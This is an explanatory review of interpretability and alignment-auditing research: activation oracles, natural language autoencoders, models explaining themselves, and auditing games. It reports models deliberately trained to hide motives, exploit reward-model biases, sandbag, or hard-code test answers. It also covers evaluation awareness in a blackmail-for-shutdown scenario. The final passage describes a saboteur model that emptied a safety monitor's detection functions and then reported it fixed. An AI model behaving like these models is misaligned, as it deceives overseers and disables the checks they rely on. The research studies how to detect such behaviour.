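Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a broader mixture of about a million examples. The mixture included questions like those in LatentQA, yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive, and a task of predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. An activation oracle is a model trained this way to answer any question about activations.

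The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the placeholder's own activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is the subject model's activation and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it. Activations from different layers therefore all arrive at the same scale.

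Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never state it. The oracle received activations from a prompt demanding the word and was asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. On the fourth, a method that only prompts the model did better.

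An oracle could answer questions by reconstructing the original text from the activations, which would tell people little they couldn't learn by reading the text. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained subject models on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave oracles activations from a sentence containing only a person's name and asked questions such as what that person's favourite food was. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of these questions correctly, against 5 percent for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. So oracles can recover some information that isn't in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

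Oracles also guess often, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 percent. The question can also suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the subject model represents the user as Russian may answer yes because that sounds plausible.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

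An auditor may not know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe an activation without a question, and to learn from activations whose contents nobody knows. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the subject model:

- **The verbaliser** receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes four or five short passages describing the activation.
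- **The reconstructor** reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. It is a copy cut off after the layer the activation came from. A learned adjustment converts its activation on the last token into the reconstruction.

The subject model itself doesn't change. With *h* for its activation, *V* for the verbaliser and *R* for the reconstructor, training tries to minimise

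*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², where *z* is a description written by *V* from *h*

To report the result, the researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained (FVE) = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

Exact copies of the subject model train badly because the verbaliser at first writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both copies a "warm start" using summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

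The two models then train together. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the subject model's activation is (0.6, 0.8) just after it reads "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the first line of a rhyming couplet. The verbaliser writes several descriptions, and two are shown here with invented numbers.

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couplet that will end on "rabbit" | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.01 | −0.01 |
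| A recipe for carrot soup | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by making outputs with higher rewards more likely. The average reward is −0.13, so the first description, which scored above it, becomes more likely, and the second, which scored below it, becomes less likely. A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from the style of the warm start. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its outputs for *both* descriptions closer to (0.6, 0.8). If guessing the average activation would give an error of 0.40, the FVE here is 1 − 0.13/0.40, or about 0.68. The NLAs for Claude reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

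The verbaliser can be a different model from the one it interprets. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a verbaliser based on a 4-billion-weight model, trained by a different method, beat verbalisers matched to larger subject models.

### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them on five kinds of information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved as FVE rose for all three models, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus NLA went from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test. The Opus NLA scored highest on four of the five tests, but the three NLAs had different training budgets, so this isn't clear evidence that more capable models make better verbalisers.

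A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses information that the subject model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

Interventions give stronger evidence that a description refers to something the model uses. For the couplet about the carrot, the NLA indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Opus's activation. With a strong enough change, Opus stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit" and switched to "mouse" or "house", though the change worked only about half the time and some endings were garbled.

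That edit could have succeeded just by making the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, a user asked Opus for an odd number, but Opus had been told in its system prompt (the operator's instructions) that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation, Opus gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the activation represented the reward. However, Opus's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

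### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before Opus switched to it. This led researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

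In another case, a coding tool gave 492 as the answer to an arithmetic problem, and Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before seeing the tool's answer. Circuit tracing supported this, showing that Opus relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus was representing a situation as a test. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about real use if the model recognises the test. In one scenario, Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It didn't, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

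To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus's written output never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive coding and 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations on Claude.ai.

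These percentages are useful for comparison but don't measure how strongly Opus "believed" it was in a test, because a single description can flag a transcript. If each description were flagged independently, flagging about one in 290 would be enough to flag 16 percent of transcripts. The method can also miss clear cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a separate AI grader that looked for mentions of testing in Opus's written output. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a written mention of testing didn't refer to testing.

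The rate did change as expected when the researchers intervened. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic left the rate the same or lowered it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but object that it might represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, not a belief about being tested. The steering result doesn't establish that the state is a belief, but it makes formatting alone a less likely explanation, because the direction came from prompts stating that a test was under way.

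### An auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent find a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The researchers trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which claimed that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

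The auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that Haiku was exploiting known biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive connecting it to the other behaviours.

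NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, where a search for "reward model" quickly turned up the fictitious study. They also didn't help agents find significantly more of Haiku's odd behaviours.

The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the study. It might have detected chocolate in an activation and filled in the motive from that information. A comparison of two NLAs that started from the same weights counts against this as a full explanation. The one trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, but the one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions that mentioned only individual biases. Because each NLA reads a single layer,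 an auditor who picks the wrong one can miss the motive, and nobody auditing an unfamiliar model would know in advance which layer to choose.

### False details

One NLA description of the carrot couplet mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 project from the MATS research programme, found that 64 percent of the Opus NLA's claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 percent of its claims about particular people or things and 24 percent of its claims about specific details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined.

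Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other methods. But the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true text

The reconstructor learns from whatever the verbaliser writes. If the verbaliser always wrote "soup" for activations about rabbits, the reconstructor could learn to turn "soup" into a rabbit activation. The pair would then score well using a private code that misleads human readers.

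Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar in early runs without the warm start, where some descriptions became garbled even as FVE rose. They tested the finished NLAs for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but much weaker evidence against one made of false claims, because these changes preserve what the descriptions claim.

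*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found codes of this second kind in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. Consistently, pairs trained together came to rely on false statements for reconstruction, and two natural changes to the training failed to prevent this. One change rewarded the verbaliser for grounded statements, but the score rose because the metric began counting different sentences.

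The MATS project showed that reconstruction in a real language model can depend little on whether the text is true. Its researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one the usual warm start and gave the other summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

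Training on reconstruction even made the ordinary NLA less accurate than it had been after the warm start, when 21 percent of its claims were plausible. Part of the explanation may be that both NLAs usually quoted the last token correctly. A third NLA, trained to describe only the end of the text, scored 0.67, so the rest of a description may add little to the score. These NLAs were much less accurate than the one for Opus, and the project tested only one small, older model.

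Training on reconstruction discourages some useless text. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start, the verbaliser stopped writing it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space that the verbaliser could use to tell activations apart. A false statement can still persist if it varies with the activation, because it can then help with reconstruction.

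Even without a code, the verbaliser can embellish, because it is a full language model that can infer a likely context from an activation and fill in the details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus NLA named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. It also sometimes quoted real sentences from the input, but it couldn't reproduce a long text in full, because the descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training contexts were longer.

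Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time to test whether the reconstructor could be used to detect such embellishments. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true. Šekrst and Geld argue that this ordering reflects how close a claim's wording is to the right activation, and that deleting true claims raises the error most because they are usually closest.

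These accuracy figures all cover claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. They don't show how often an NLA's descriptions of the model's plans or beliefs are correct. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" might be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. The claim about softening bad news could then be false without lowering the score, and only an intervention could test it.

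In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a model to write example texts. When the subject model reads these texts, they produce activations pointing in nearly the same direction as the one under study. Anyone can check an example by running it through the subject model, so the method needs no trained reconstructor that could share a code with the writer. On activations it hadn't seen in training, a version for Qwen3.6-27B produced closer matches than an NLA did. But its output is a set of examples, so a person or another model still has to work out what they have in common.

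## Is a model explained better by a stronger model or by itself?

Models that describe another model's activations in words usually start as copies of that model. If only general capability mattered, it would be better to start from the strongest model available. Li and colleagues tested whether copies have privileged access, meaning that a model trained to explain itself is more accurate than other models trained to explain it. In their main experiment, a copy of the model being explained beat a model almost nine times its size. But a close relative of the explained model did about as well as the copy, so the advantage may come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

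### Training a model to explain itself

Li and colleagues trained explainers to answer three kinds of question about a subject model:

- **Features.** What kind of input makes this feature fire?
- **Activation patching.** If an activation from the Rome prompt replaces one in the Paris prompt, does the output change, and to what?
- **Hints.** The subject answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: B". Would its answer change without the hint, and to what?

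The correct answers for features were published labels. For the other two questions, the researchers ran the interventions and recorded what happened.

In the feature experiments, the subject was Llama-3.1-8B. The explainer receives a feature's direction in place of a word and learns to write the feature's label. Llama-3.1-70B can't take these directions unchanged, because it works with lists of 8,192 numbers and the subject's directions have 4,096. A projection Π, a grid of learned weights, converts a direction *v* into a list Π*v* of the right length. The researchers started the projection either from random weights or from weights fitted in advance so that, when both models read the same text, the subject's converted activations came as close as possible to the 70B model's.

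The researchers trained all the explainers only on SAE features, then tested them on held-out features and on full activations. In the table, the feature score is a language model's rating of how well a description matches the published label, and the activation score is a simulation score. Both are out of 100. Similarity measures how closely the explainer's activations match the subject's on the same text.

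| Explainer | Similarity | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject itself) | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | – | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, random projection | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of 5 attempts | identical | 40.1 | 43.3 |

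The 70B model's low scores on full activations don't show that it is a poor interpreter. Much of its difficulty was in reading the subject's activations, since fitting the projection in advance raised its score from 12.6 to 33.8. On new features, which resembled its training data, it scored within about two points of the copy. The copy had a large lead only on full activations, which were unlike the training data, and there even an untrained copy beat the trained 70B model. So the copy seems to have had most of this advantage before training, because its layers already process activations like these.

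The copy also needed far fewer labelled examples than Qwen3-8B, which is useful because good labels are expensive. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8 percent of the total, the copy reached 89 percent of its final score on full activations, while Qwen3-8B reached 46 percent of its own, much lower final score.

### The same model or a similar one?

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access, but they also find that similarity of activations predicts how well an explainer does. Similarity explains the table better than privileged access does. Llama-3-8B, a different model from the subject, scored 49.3 on full activations against the copy's 49.7, a gap smaller than the standard error. When Gemma-2-9B was the subject, its instruction-tuned version described its features much better than Gemma did itself (57.1 against 43.5). The tuned version's activations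 probably differed a little from the subject's, but its greater skill at following instructions outweighed that difference.

Llama-3-8B is closely related to the subject model, though. It has the same architecture and very similar training, and its activations line up almost perfectly with the subject's. Two models trained separately from scratch could represent the same concepts along completely different directions. The result therefore shows that a model other than the subject can explain it, but not that any equally capable model could.

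The other two tasks leave the question open because they didn't include a closely related model. Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of patching itself 64.0 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's result 54.1 percent of the time. On the hint questions, the figures were 83.4 and 58.1 percent. When Llama was the subject, Llama did better on both tasks, so Qwen didn't predict itself better just because it was the stronger model.

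Much of the Qwen explainer's advantage over Llama on patching has little to do with reading activations. The Qwen explainer still got 59.9 percent right without the activation, more than Llama did with it. It could probably predict how Qwen would respond to the text because it would have responded in much the same way.

### What happens to the premise about capability?

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a different model, the explainer, on far more examples of the subject's activations. An adapter converts each activation into a series of inputs for the explainer. The adapter first trains on 469,000 examples in which the explainer has to reconstruct the original text. The adapter and explainer then train together on 950,000 questions about such texts, such as what a person's profession was.

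The table gives results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer, and higher is better.

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the subject itself) | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.388 |

With this much training, an unrelated model can match the subject, and the largest Qwen model scored slightly higher. That lead is too small to mean much, but the contrast with the 70B model's poor result is clear. Similarity may mainly reduce the training data an explainer needs, with capability helping again once the explainer can read the activations. The same 4-billion-weight Qwen model also scored 0.377 on activations from Yi-1.5-34B, which is more than eight times its size. But all these questions are about the text the subject read, not how the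 subject uses it.

The bootstrapping argument treats an explainer's skill as a function of its capability alone, written *S*(*c*) in the earlier inequality. For explainers that take in activations directly, skill also depends on how well the explainer can read that particular subject. Before a developer can use a newer, stronger model to read a subject's activations, it has to train a translation for that subject, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also needs a separate adapter for each layer. A copy of the subject avoids most of this extra training, which favours the version of the argument in which models explain their equals. The problem doesn't affect explainers that work from text and measurements, such as GPT-4 labelling neurons or an agent running patching experiments.

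In a chain of models, an old model may still read its successor's activations fairly well if developers made the successor by continuing to train the old model, but it will probably need a new translation of those activations if they trained the successor from scratch.

### Do models know their own behaviour?

A model could also have an advantage in predicting what it will do, even if it can't describe its internals. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should reply "u" when asked for the second character of its answer. It has to do this without first writing out the answer or any reasoning.

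Each model trained on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and other models trained on the same number of questions about it. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions.

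The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further to predict itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, so it wasn't just repeating facts it had learned about itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the main character of a story they would write.

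If the explanation is right, self-prediction adds little on such tasks, because anyone can run the model and see what it does. It would be more useful for tendencies that are hard to see in a single answer. In the closest thing to a test of this, Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from hints or questions like "Are you sure?" (74.5 against 76.5 percent).

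Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each may predict itself best only because the other is too different to predict it well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seed. They measured which of two sentences each model considered more probable, then asked it which was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found that they didn't. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as that trend predicted.

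The two studies are compatible. Song and colleagues didn't train their models for the task, and the models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at predicting themselves before training. Neither study trained a very similar model to predict the subject, which would show whether similarity is enough for accurate prediction. The closest test, with Llama-3-8B, concerned features rather than behaviour, and the related model matched the subject's copy.

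Even a model's accurate self-report can be an ordinary inference from text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that seemed to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. A different model that read the same prompt and output guessed the temperature just as well. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in tasks where models predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models.

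### Noticing an injected thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed Claude models' activations and asked whether they noticed, to rule out answers guessed from the text. In one trial, Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters, subtracted those for a control prompt, and added the difference to Claude Opus 4.1's activations. Opus reported what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, before the injection had influenced any words from which Opus could have inferred the thought.

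Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best, succeeding about 20 percent of the time with the best layer and strength. This is some evidence that the ability grows with capability, although training methods also made a large difference. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report no false alarms in similar experiments and trace the ability mainly to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also report that a trained steering vector improved detection by about 75 percent, so by their account models can do more than they usually show.

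What the models detect is less clear. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used the prompt to push a model towards a concept without altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even after being told to distinguish the two cases. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models could often tell that something was wrong but not what, and made up answers using common, concrete concepts.

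A report that something is unusual is much less useful for interpretation than a report of what it is. At best, these experiments show that a model can sometimes name a concept active inside it. They don't show that it can explain a computation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

### Is self-explanation circular?

The objection that using a model to explain itself is circular can mean several things. One is that a system can't hold a complete account of itself. Llama-3.1-8B's weights, for example, take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. Unless they contain a lot of redundancy, a full description of them would leave no room in the model for anything else. The description would also have to cover the part of the model that stores it.

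This is a good argument against a complete account, but explainers produce partial ones. A copy can describe one feature at a time and store the descriptions in a file. It is also separate from the model it explains, which doesn't change. Li and colleagues changed only the explainer's weights, so strictly speaking their trained copy explains the model it used to be. Retraining leaves a new model that nobody has explained, and an outside test can confirm only the parts of an account that it covers. But a stronger explainer wouldn't remove the practical limit, because people couldn't read 16 gigabytes of explanation, whichever model wrote it.

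A copy may also share the subject's blind spots. A shared false belief needn't matter. If the subject wrongly treats a poisonous mushroom as edible, the copy can truthfully report this, and a person can spot the mistake. The danger is greater when the copy fails to recognize that something influences the subject at all. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing a hint would change its answer only 8.6 percent of the time, but this happened in two-thirds of the test cases. Its predictions were exactly right 8.9 percent of the time before training and 83.4 percent afterwards.

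When a copy of a model is used to explain that model, retraining the copy can remove a blind spot if researchers suspect the blind spot and can find the right answers by experiment. An outside test can also expose a false claim, but it can't test a claim the copy never made. Such omissions are harder to notice in a partial explanation, because readers expect it to leave things out. A different model may share some of the original model's blind spots, but a copy is more likely to share them.

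The most serious form of the objection is that a copy shares the subject's motives. If the subject is hiding a goal, its copy may have the same reason to hide it. The copy can do this by giving a partial explanation in which every statement is true but the goal is left out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* rates self-explanation low for robustness to deception and calls for independent validation. It rates automated interpretability equally low, so replacing the copy with another AI doesn't by itself solve the problem.

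Retraining helps less with motives than with blind spots. Researchers can reward a copy for accurate answers only where they know the truth, so a scheming model could still be honest only on work people can grade, a problem Carlsmith raises. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tries to make disclosure more general. It trains many copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. It then trains a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, and tests it on copies left out of that training. Using new copies is a better test than asking about familiar cases, but researchers created all of these behaviours deliberately, and a motive that arose by accident might be harder to bring out.

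An outside test, such as a patching experiment, is a stronger check because its result doesn't depend on why the copy made its prediction. It works best when researchers choose the question and the copy has to give a specific answer, such as "the output would change to Italy". The copy can still lie, but it can't avoid the subject, and the experiment will show that its answer was wrong. If the copy chooses what to talk about, it can pass every test and still conceal its goal. Li and colleagues likewise say that when the stakes are high, people must always check self-descriptions with more rigorous methods.

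The result for Llama-3-8B suggests that a developer could keep most of a copy's advantage, with less of this risk, by using as the explainer an earlier version of the subject saved before the suspected motive appeared. If its activations were still similar enough to the subject's, it could explain the subject about as well as a copy. It would probably share many of the subject's blind spots, and the developer would need some idea of when the motive first appeared.

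## Do AI interpreters find problems planted in a model?

A model used to interpret a copy of itself could hide the copy's goal by leaving it out of an otherwise true explanation. To test whether an investigator would find such a goal, researchers can plant one. In an auditing game, one team trains a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden goal, a secret or a bad habit, and an investigator who doesn't know what was planted tries to find it.

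The first team knows what it planted, so it can check whether the investigator's answer is right. Ordinary interpretation has no such answer key, so when an audit of a new model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed a problem.

People played these games before AI agents did. Anthropic gave four teams a model that secretly exploited biases in reward models, the same hidden motive as in the later autoencoder audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the motive. But people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and few are expert enough to play. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it many times with and without a tool and measure what the tool adds.

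### Anthropic's auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three agents that play such games. One is an investigator that can talk to the subject model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, which it then confirmed.

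The investigator found the hidden goal in 13 percent of single runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42 percent. If runs succeeded independently, the chance that at least one of four found the goal would be about 43 percent (1 − 0.87⁴). Combining many runs therefore helped less than it could have, either because the agents fixated on the same wrong ideas or because the right one wasn't recognised when their findings were combined.

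Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. In the autoencoder audit, agents likewise rarely won unless they had an autoencoder or could search the training data. However, Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, so the investigator might succeed less often on an unfamiliar game.

The other two agents study behaviour. One builds tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, and in 88 percent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours but left many transcripts for a person to review. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours: holding back effort on research and hard-coding the answers to programming tests. Both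 appear only on particular kinds of task, which may be why a broad search missed them.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, to make 56 models. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions and works better.

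The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the subject model, can use at most one other tool, and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them is correct. The table shows its average success rate across all 56 models for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with bulk prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with bulk prompts | 53.2% |
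| Forced openings, with bulk prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without bulk prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They take the model out of its usual role by having it continue raw text, write the user's next message, or carry on from an opening the investigator chose. A second model writes up to 100 varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results together. The tools added nothing without this second model.

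Five other tools do use the model's internals: SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models that KTO had made more secretive.

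Even where access to a model's internals helped, studying its behaviour could reveal as much. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 run of 16 by chat alone, in 8 when it could see SAE features about AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 when it could send prompts in bulk that had the model complete text or continue from a forced opening. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, no tool for examining internals helped. But when the investigator had that model write user messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs of 16.

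### Why useful evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model judge separately whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. It also followed false leads, because honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have. In other cases it failed to form the right hypothesis from the right evidence. For a model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check for hard-coding.

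The evidence is mixed on whether examining a model's internals helps most when the model is secretive and its answers are least informative. *Pando* (2026) supports this idea with models that follow a planted decision rule, such as when to buy a car. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every method that used internals. Some of those methods helped when the explanations were missing or misleading. In AuditBench, however, internal tools did worst on the most secretive models. Those models still showed their behaviour in conversation, so a noisy tool may have distracted the investigator from evidence available there.

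Internals alone may not be enough either. GPT-6 Astra, for example, couldn't identify a sycophantic version of Gemma from its weights.

### Following the links in a circuit

Most of AuditBench's internal tools show which concepts are active in a model but not how one leads to another. An attribution graph shows both by linking the features active on a prompt to the features they influence, as in the Dallas circuit. Experts can take hours to get a safety finding from a graph. Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents follow the links to answer questions in plain English. Their paper, *Circuit Oracle*, was accepted at two workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML.

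In one task, the agents had to detect whether a prediction depended on spurious features, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer but aren't a reason for it. In another, they looked for hidden knowledge in "taboo" models, which researchers train not to reveal a particular word. On both tasks, Circuit Oracle roughly matched or outperformed specialised methods that don't use the graph.

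The taboo result is weak evidence about harder secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) proposed a taboo model and found that existing methods could already extract its secret. It suggested that a full evaluation would need more sophisticated models. But Circuit Oracle has a practical advantage for the bootstrapping argument because it uses off-the-shelf agents with written instructions and a few tools. Researchers can replace these agents with stronger ones without training an explainer for the task.

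### Can an audit catch an open saboteur?

Anthropic already uses Claude to write research code, monitor other agents and help assess new models, so a misaligned Claude model could sabotage its successor. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would detect such a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, without training them to evade audits, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs.

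The researcher classified all five correctly and was more than 97 percent sure about the saboteurs. In one transcript, an engineer asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

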